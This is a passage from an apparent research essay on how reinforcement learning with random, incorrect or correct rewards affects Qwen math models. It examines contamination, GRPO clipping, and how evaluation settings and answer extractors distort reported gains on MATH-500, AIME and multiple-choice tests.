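With this reward, the 7B model improved steadily. Its average reward rose above the untrained model's best in 16 attempts, so training did more than make the model's occasional good answers more frequent. Random rewards and incorrect labels made training unstable and brought at most small improvements on 5-step problems, which faded on 10-step problems. A reward for wrong answers made performance collapse. Wu and colleagues report these results as curves of average reward, not percentages of correct answers, so they can't be compared directly with MATH-500 scores.

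The experiment shows that random rewards don't help with everything, and that a reward for accuracy can improve a Qwen model on problems it has never seen. Wu and colleagues also conclude that contamination is the main reason why spurious rewards work on MATH-500, but the new test differs from MATH-500 in more than contamination. It has no word problems, needs no choice of method and requires long decimal calculations, so a habit that helps on competition problems might be useless here even if the model had memorised no answers.

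Shao and colleagues found that random, incorrect-label and format rewards each raised the 7B model's score on AIME 2024 by about 10 points. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model, rewards other than correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Because the two tests have nearly the same type of problem, this difference supports the contamination account, although each test has only 30 problems.

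### Why random rewards might help at all

Random rewards carry no information, so they should not push the model in any particular direction on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the exception to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one round of training can move a token's probability. Once the probability has risen by more than 20%, above-average rewards no longer push it up, but below-average rewards still push it down. After a fall of more than 20%, only above-average rewards still move it, pushing it back up. A token that starts at 0.85 never meets the extra downward push, because its probability would have to reach 1.02, while one that starts at 0.02 meets it at 0.024. Clipping therefore favours what the model already tends to write. Shao and colleagues called this a conjecture in June 2025 but present it as the explanation in the February 2026 revision.

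Their experiments only partly support the clipping explanation. Without clipping, random rewards brought no reliable improvement, but some runs still reached high scores by chance. Two of the three ways of preventing clipping also cut the number of weight updates to an eighth. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, an ICLR paper, Chen and colleagues (2026) agree that clipping makes outputs more predictable under spurious rewards, but find that predictability alone doesn't improve performance. Wang and colleagues gained 27 points by encouraging more varied tokens, which suggests that greater predictability isn't necessary either. Clipping helps only if the habit it strengthens suits the task. Qwen2.5-Math's habit of writing code does, but an instruction-tuned OLMo model wrote code in 98% of its answers and got only 21% of those right, compared with 40% of the rest.

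The remaining disagreement is about what clipping strengthens. Wu and colleagues accept the mechanism but think it brings out memorised answers, because the model already gives those a high probability. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also traces the gains to memorisation, which it locates in specific layers of the network. However, it treats questions that the model gets right only after training as leaked, which assumes much of what it needs to prove. Chen and colleagues propose a model in which spurious rewards can help without contamination. They add that none of their training datasets are listed as sources for Qwen2.5-Math, but this doesn't rule out contamination of the test problems.

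## Scoring both models under the same conditions

The comparison the forum commenter asked for requires the trained weights as well as the base model. Hochlehnert and colleagues, including Prabhu, had run such comparisons before the essay appeared, using RLVR models with public weights, but they included none of the seven papers' models. Their results therefore show how much ordinary RLVR, which rewards correct answers, improves a carefully tested Qwen model, and are only indirect evidence about the disputed methods.

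### The evaluation behind the 64.3%

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran every model through the same evaluation program, on the same type of rented machine, with an answer extractor that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions. They averaged three runs on MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, and ten on the smaller AIME and AMC competition sets. Models built on Qwen2.5-Math could write up to 4,096 tokens. The 7B base model averaged 64.3% over its three MATH-500 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

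The team tuned the temperature and top-p (a cutoff that excludes improbable tokens from sampling) separately for each model and chose a suitable template. This is arguably fairer than using the same settings for both models, since a setting can favour either one. But the base model could still have done better with another prompt, since it scored 69.0% when given only the questions.

| Model | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
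|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, untrained | 64.3% | 17.3% | 20.7% | 8.7% |
| *SimpleRL-Zoo* | 76.9% | 30.1% | 22.7% | 10.7% |
| LIMR | 76.5% | 34.9% | 30.7% | 7.8% |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4% | 34.4% | 28.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen's instruction-tuned version | 82.9% | 35.0% | 15.7% | 10.7% |

The three RLVR models in the middle rows gained between 12.2 and 15.1 points on MATH-500, and about as much or more on Minerva Math. The essay's mixed comparisons had left gains of 14.2 points for correct-answer rewards in *Spurious Rewards* and 14.9 for one-shot training, so those figures are at least plausible. On AIME 2025, however, none of the three models clearly improved.

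Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that RL brings only modest gains. They found statistically significant improvements for the Qwen base models, so their statement in one summary that the gains are not meaningful is too strong for those models. Their criticism that Qwen's own instruction tuning usually does as well as RL or better is better supported. The main exception is Open-Reasoner-Zero, whose RLVR training raised the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 64.6% to 83.9% on MATH-500, compared with 77.1% for the instruction-tuned version.

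The results were much worse for RL on models that had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Open-RS3, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way, scored 29.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for its starting model. Open-RS3's developers had reported 46.7%. DeepScaleR, which had the same starting model, improved more, scoring 37.0%.

AIME scores also depend heavily on chance, because each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine reasoning models 20 times each and found that AIME 2024 scores could vary by up to 15 points when only the random seed changed. Across their benchmarks, changing the temperature also moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p moved them by up to 8. Moving a model to a different computer cluster changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. A single AIME run is therefore weak evidence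 of a small gain. But seed variation can't account for the disputed 15 points in the 7B model's MATH-500 baseline.

### The same weights in a second evaluation

Giving the trained model more attempts than the base model also inflates the gain. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in eight tries. If a paper reports that figure for the trained model and single-attempt accuracy for the base model, most of the difference comes from the extra tries. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that mismatches like this are one reason to treat claimed reasoning gains as provisional. They tested a large set of models with the same family of prompts and the same checker, and averaged accuracy over 32 separate answers to each problem.

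The table shows how the measured gain differs between this evaluation and the standardised one for four of the RLVR models that appear in both.

| Starting model and RL version | Benchmark | Standardised evaluation | 32-answer evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Oat-Zero | MATH | 51.7 → 73.5 (+21.8) | 66.67 → 74.20 (+7.5) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Oat-Zero | MATH | 64.3 → 79.4 (+15.1) | 67.72 → 79.20 (+11.5) |
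| R1-distilled 1.5B, DeepScaleR | AIME 2024 | 28.7 → 37.0 (+8.3) | 31.15 → 38.54 (+7.4) |
| R1-distilled 1.5B, Open-RS3 | AIME 2024 | 28.7 → 29.7 (+1.0) | 31.15 → 30.94 (−0.2) |

The two Oat-Zero rows bear on the commenter's objection. The untrained 1.5B model's scores differ by 15 points between the two evaluations, but the trained model's differ by less than a point. A better setting evidently helped the base model far more than the trained one. This supports the essay's argument, though Oat-Zero was trained on correct answers, not with any of the disputed methods. Testing both models in the same evaluation still doesn't produce a single true gain, since the 1.5B model gained 21.8 points in one evaluation and 7.5 in the other.

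Oat-Zero's AIME and AMC scores, reported as averages over 32 sampled answers, all correspond to whole numbers of problems, which such averages would rarely do. Tu and colleagues probably used greedy decoding for Oat-Zero and sampling for the base model, so the gains of 7.5 and 11.5 points may be slightly inaccurate.

The paper's main comparison is between developers' published scores for trained models and the new scores, so it shows how sensitive the scores are but not how much training helped. Comparing the new scores with the base models' scores shows which gains remain. Open-RS3's score fell from a published 46.70% to 30.94%, and the score of STILL-3, a similar model, fell from 39.33% to 31.46%. Their starting model scored 31.15%, so almost none of either gain remains. The score of Nvidia's Nemotron model, which was trained for much longer from the same starting model, fell only from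 48.13% to 45.62%, which leaves a gain of 14.5 points.

DAPO-Qwen-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with the DAPO method, had the largest remaining gain. It scored 51.56% on AIME 2024, slightly above its published 50%, while the untrained Qwen2.5-32B scored 15.62%. On AIME 2025, the score rose from 9.17% to 36.98%. That test is newer than Qwen2.5, so contamination of the base model's pretraining data is unlikely to explain the 28-point gain. Both models had the same number of attempts, but the trained model used more computation, since its median AIME 2024 answer was 6,627 tokens long and the base model's was 1,165. Longer answers don't explain Oat-Zero's gains, because its answers were about as long as its base model's.

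### The released spurious-reward weights

When Chandak, Goel and Prabhu replied to the commenter, they knew of no released weights from the seven papers. By January 2026, some weights from *Spurious Rewards* were available, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* used them to compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training. To measure the model over the course of training, it used checkpoints saved while Shao and colleagues were rewarding answers that matched incorrect labels.

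On MATH-500, 128 answers went from wrong to right, which would raise the score by 25.6 points if no right answers became wrong. That is consistent with the 24.1-point gain that Shao and colleagues reported for incorrect labels. On LiveMathBench, where the paper found no sign of contamination, the trained model scored 21.0%, only a marginal improvement. The same questions improved whether the reward was correct, incorrect or random, which the paper attributes to better formatting and abilities the model already had.

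One of the paper's later experiments suggests that the original test understated what the untrained model could do on MATH-500. The untrained model had failed every question in the wrong-to-right group, but when the experiment used questions from that group, it answered 78% correctly, compared with 98% for the trained model. The paper attributes the 78% to contamination from before the training, but that can't explain why the same weights failed these questions earlier. Some of the original failures may have been bad luck in sampling, or the two tests may have used different settings. Either way, much of the apparent gain on these questions didn't depend on the training.

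The paper also reports an attempt to suppress the neurons it associates with memorised answers. A detector meant to limit the suppression to suspicious questions triggered on 79 of the 128, and the trained model then lost 19 of its 128 correct answers. Its LiveMathBench and AIME 2025 scores did not change. This supports a role for memory in some of the gains, but the other 109 answers stayed correct.

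These experiments don't settle the commenter's objection, because they vary layers and neurons, not prompts. Settling it would require testing the untrained and spurious-reward models under the same conditions, with a better prompt than Qwen's default. The weights have been released, so someone only needs to run the evaluation.

### One set of outputs, two extractors

In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) isolated the effect of the answer extractor by scoring the same outputs twice. The study mainly concerns multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, which researchers use to check whether RLVR on mathematics improves a model more generally.

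Lyu tested seven pairs of models, each a base model and a released RLVR model trained directly from it. Each model answered the same questions under two prompts, one of which asked for the final letter in a box. Lyu scored the outputs with extractors copied from public code, some of which read only the last `\boxed{}`, and then scored the same outputs with a new extractor that also accepts an explicit statement in the text, such as "the answer is B". The new extractor applies the same rules to both models in a pair and marks an output wrong if it finds no answer.

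With `h` for the public extractor and `ω` for the new one, the calculation is:

`gain_h = acc(RL, h) - acc(base, h)`

`gain_ω = acc(RL, ω) - acc(base, ω)`

`format share = (gain_h - gain_ω) / gain_h`

In one comparison, Qwen2.5-7B and the *SimpleRL-Zoo* model trained from it answered 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a science test. On a question about a runner's average speed, the base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and the trained model put B in a box. Both were right, but an extractor that read only boxed answers gave credit only to the trained model. Over all 500 questions, the trained model's gain was 30.6 points with that extractor and 9.8 with the new one. The other 20.8 points, or 68% of the 30.6-point gain, came from where the models wrote their answers.

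Even a gain of 9.8 points is probably too high. With Qwen's own extractor, which also looks for letters in the text, the base model scored 87.0% and the gain was only 1 point. That extractor found 43 correct base-model answers that Lyu's had missed, mostly because the model had written out the chosen option on a separate line. When language models graded the answers to a sample of 80 of these questions, the base and trained models scored the same.

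Lyu pooled the 46 comparisons in which the public extractor showed a clear gain and the new extractor could read enough of both models' outputs. They came from four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on three multiple-choice tests. The average gain fell from 22.5 points with the public extractor to 4.0 with the new one, a format share of 82%. The share was 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer and 77% when language models replaced Lyu's extractor. Including every readable comparison with any gain or loss lowered the share to 75%.

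The choice of public extractor matters more. The format share was about 85% with the two extractors that read only boxes but 56% with Qwen's. Lyu also applied the box-first extractors to these tests, which the extractors' developers don't do. The 82% therefore doesn't estimate how much of any published gain is false. For example, the *SimpleRL-Zoo* paper reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 38.0% to 56.6% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but it used a different prompt and sampling method, and Lyu did not reproduce that evaluation. In an early trial with another prompt, the format share for this pair on MMLU was only 31%.

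The result was very different for the mathematics benchmarks at the centre of the dispute. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both the base and the trained models boxed 96% to 97% of the answers that Lyu's extractor could read. In the eight comparisons that showed a clear gain, all with Qwen models, the box-only extractors measured an average gain of 9.7 points and Lyu's extractor measured 9.6. Missing boxes therefore explain almost none of the mathematical gain for these models, which agrees with the rescoring test that Wang and colleagues ran on the 1.5B model. Some extractors understated the gain. One that takes the last number in the output measured about a quarter less gain than Lyu's.

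Lyu also tested Qwen2.5-32B and its DAPO version on the multiple-choice tests and found a format share of 2.1%, with a 95% interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. When asked for a box, this base model used one in 99.2% of its outputs, compared with 42.2% for the smaller base models, so training had little to correct. But only two of the nine comparisons used that prompt. In the other seven, neither model boxed many answers, and the low share is partly a coincidence because the box-only extractors measured gains of about the right size from a small fraction of the outputs. Lyu had decided in advance that a share below 40% here would limit the main finding to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. However, a single pair can't show whether size, the training method or the base model made the difference.

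Other 2026 studies that Lyu reviews found larger format effects in mathematics. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, ran their own training and found that mostly the format carried over from GSM8K to MATH-500. Accuracy rose far more when they accepted only answers in the trained format than when they scored leniently. This need not contradict Lyu's near-zero result, because a model that already boxes nearly all its answers can gain almost nothing by learning to box them.

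In *Test-Time RL Alignment Exposes Task Familiarity Artifacts in LLM Benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) gave every model, including the base models, extra reinforcement learning to adapt it to the benchmark. The gap between base models and fine-tuned ones, including *SimpleRL-Zoo*, then largely disappeared. This makes the earlier training look less important, but the base models had by then received reinforcement learning too, so they were no longer an untrained baseline. Two studies that changed only the prompt format, *Reachability Is Not Realization* (2026) and *Pass@k Is Not a Property of a Model* (2026), found that part of the gain remained.
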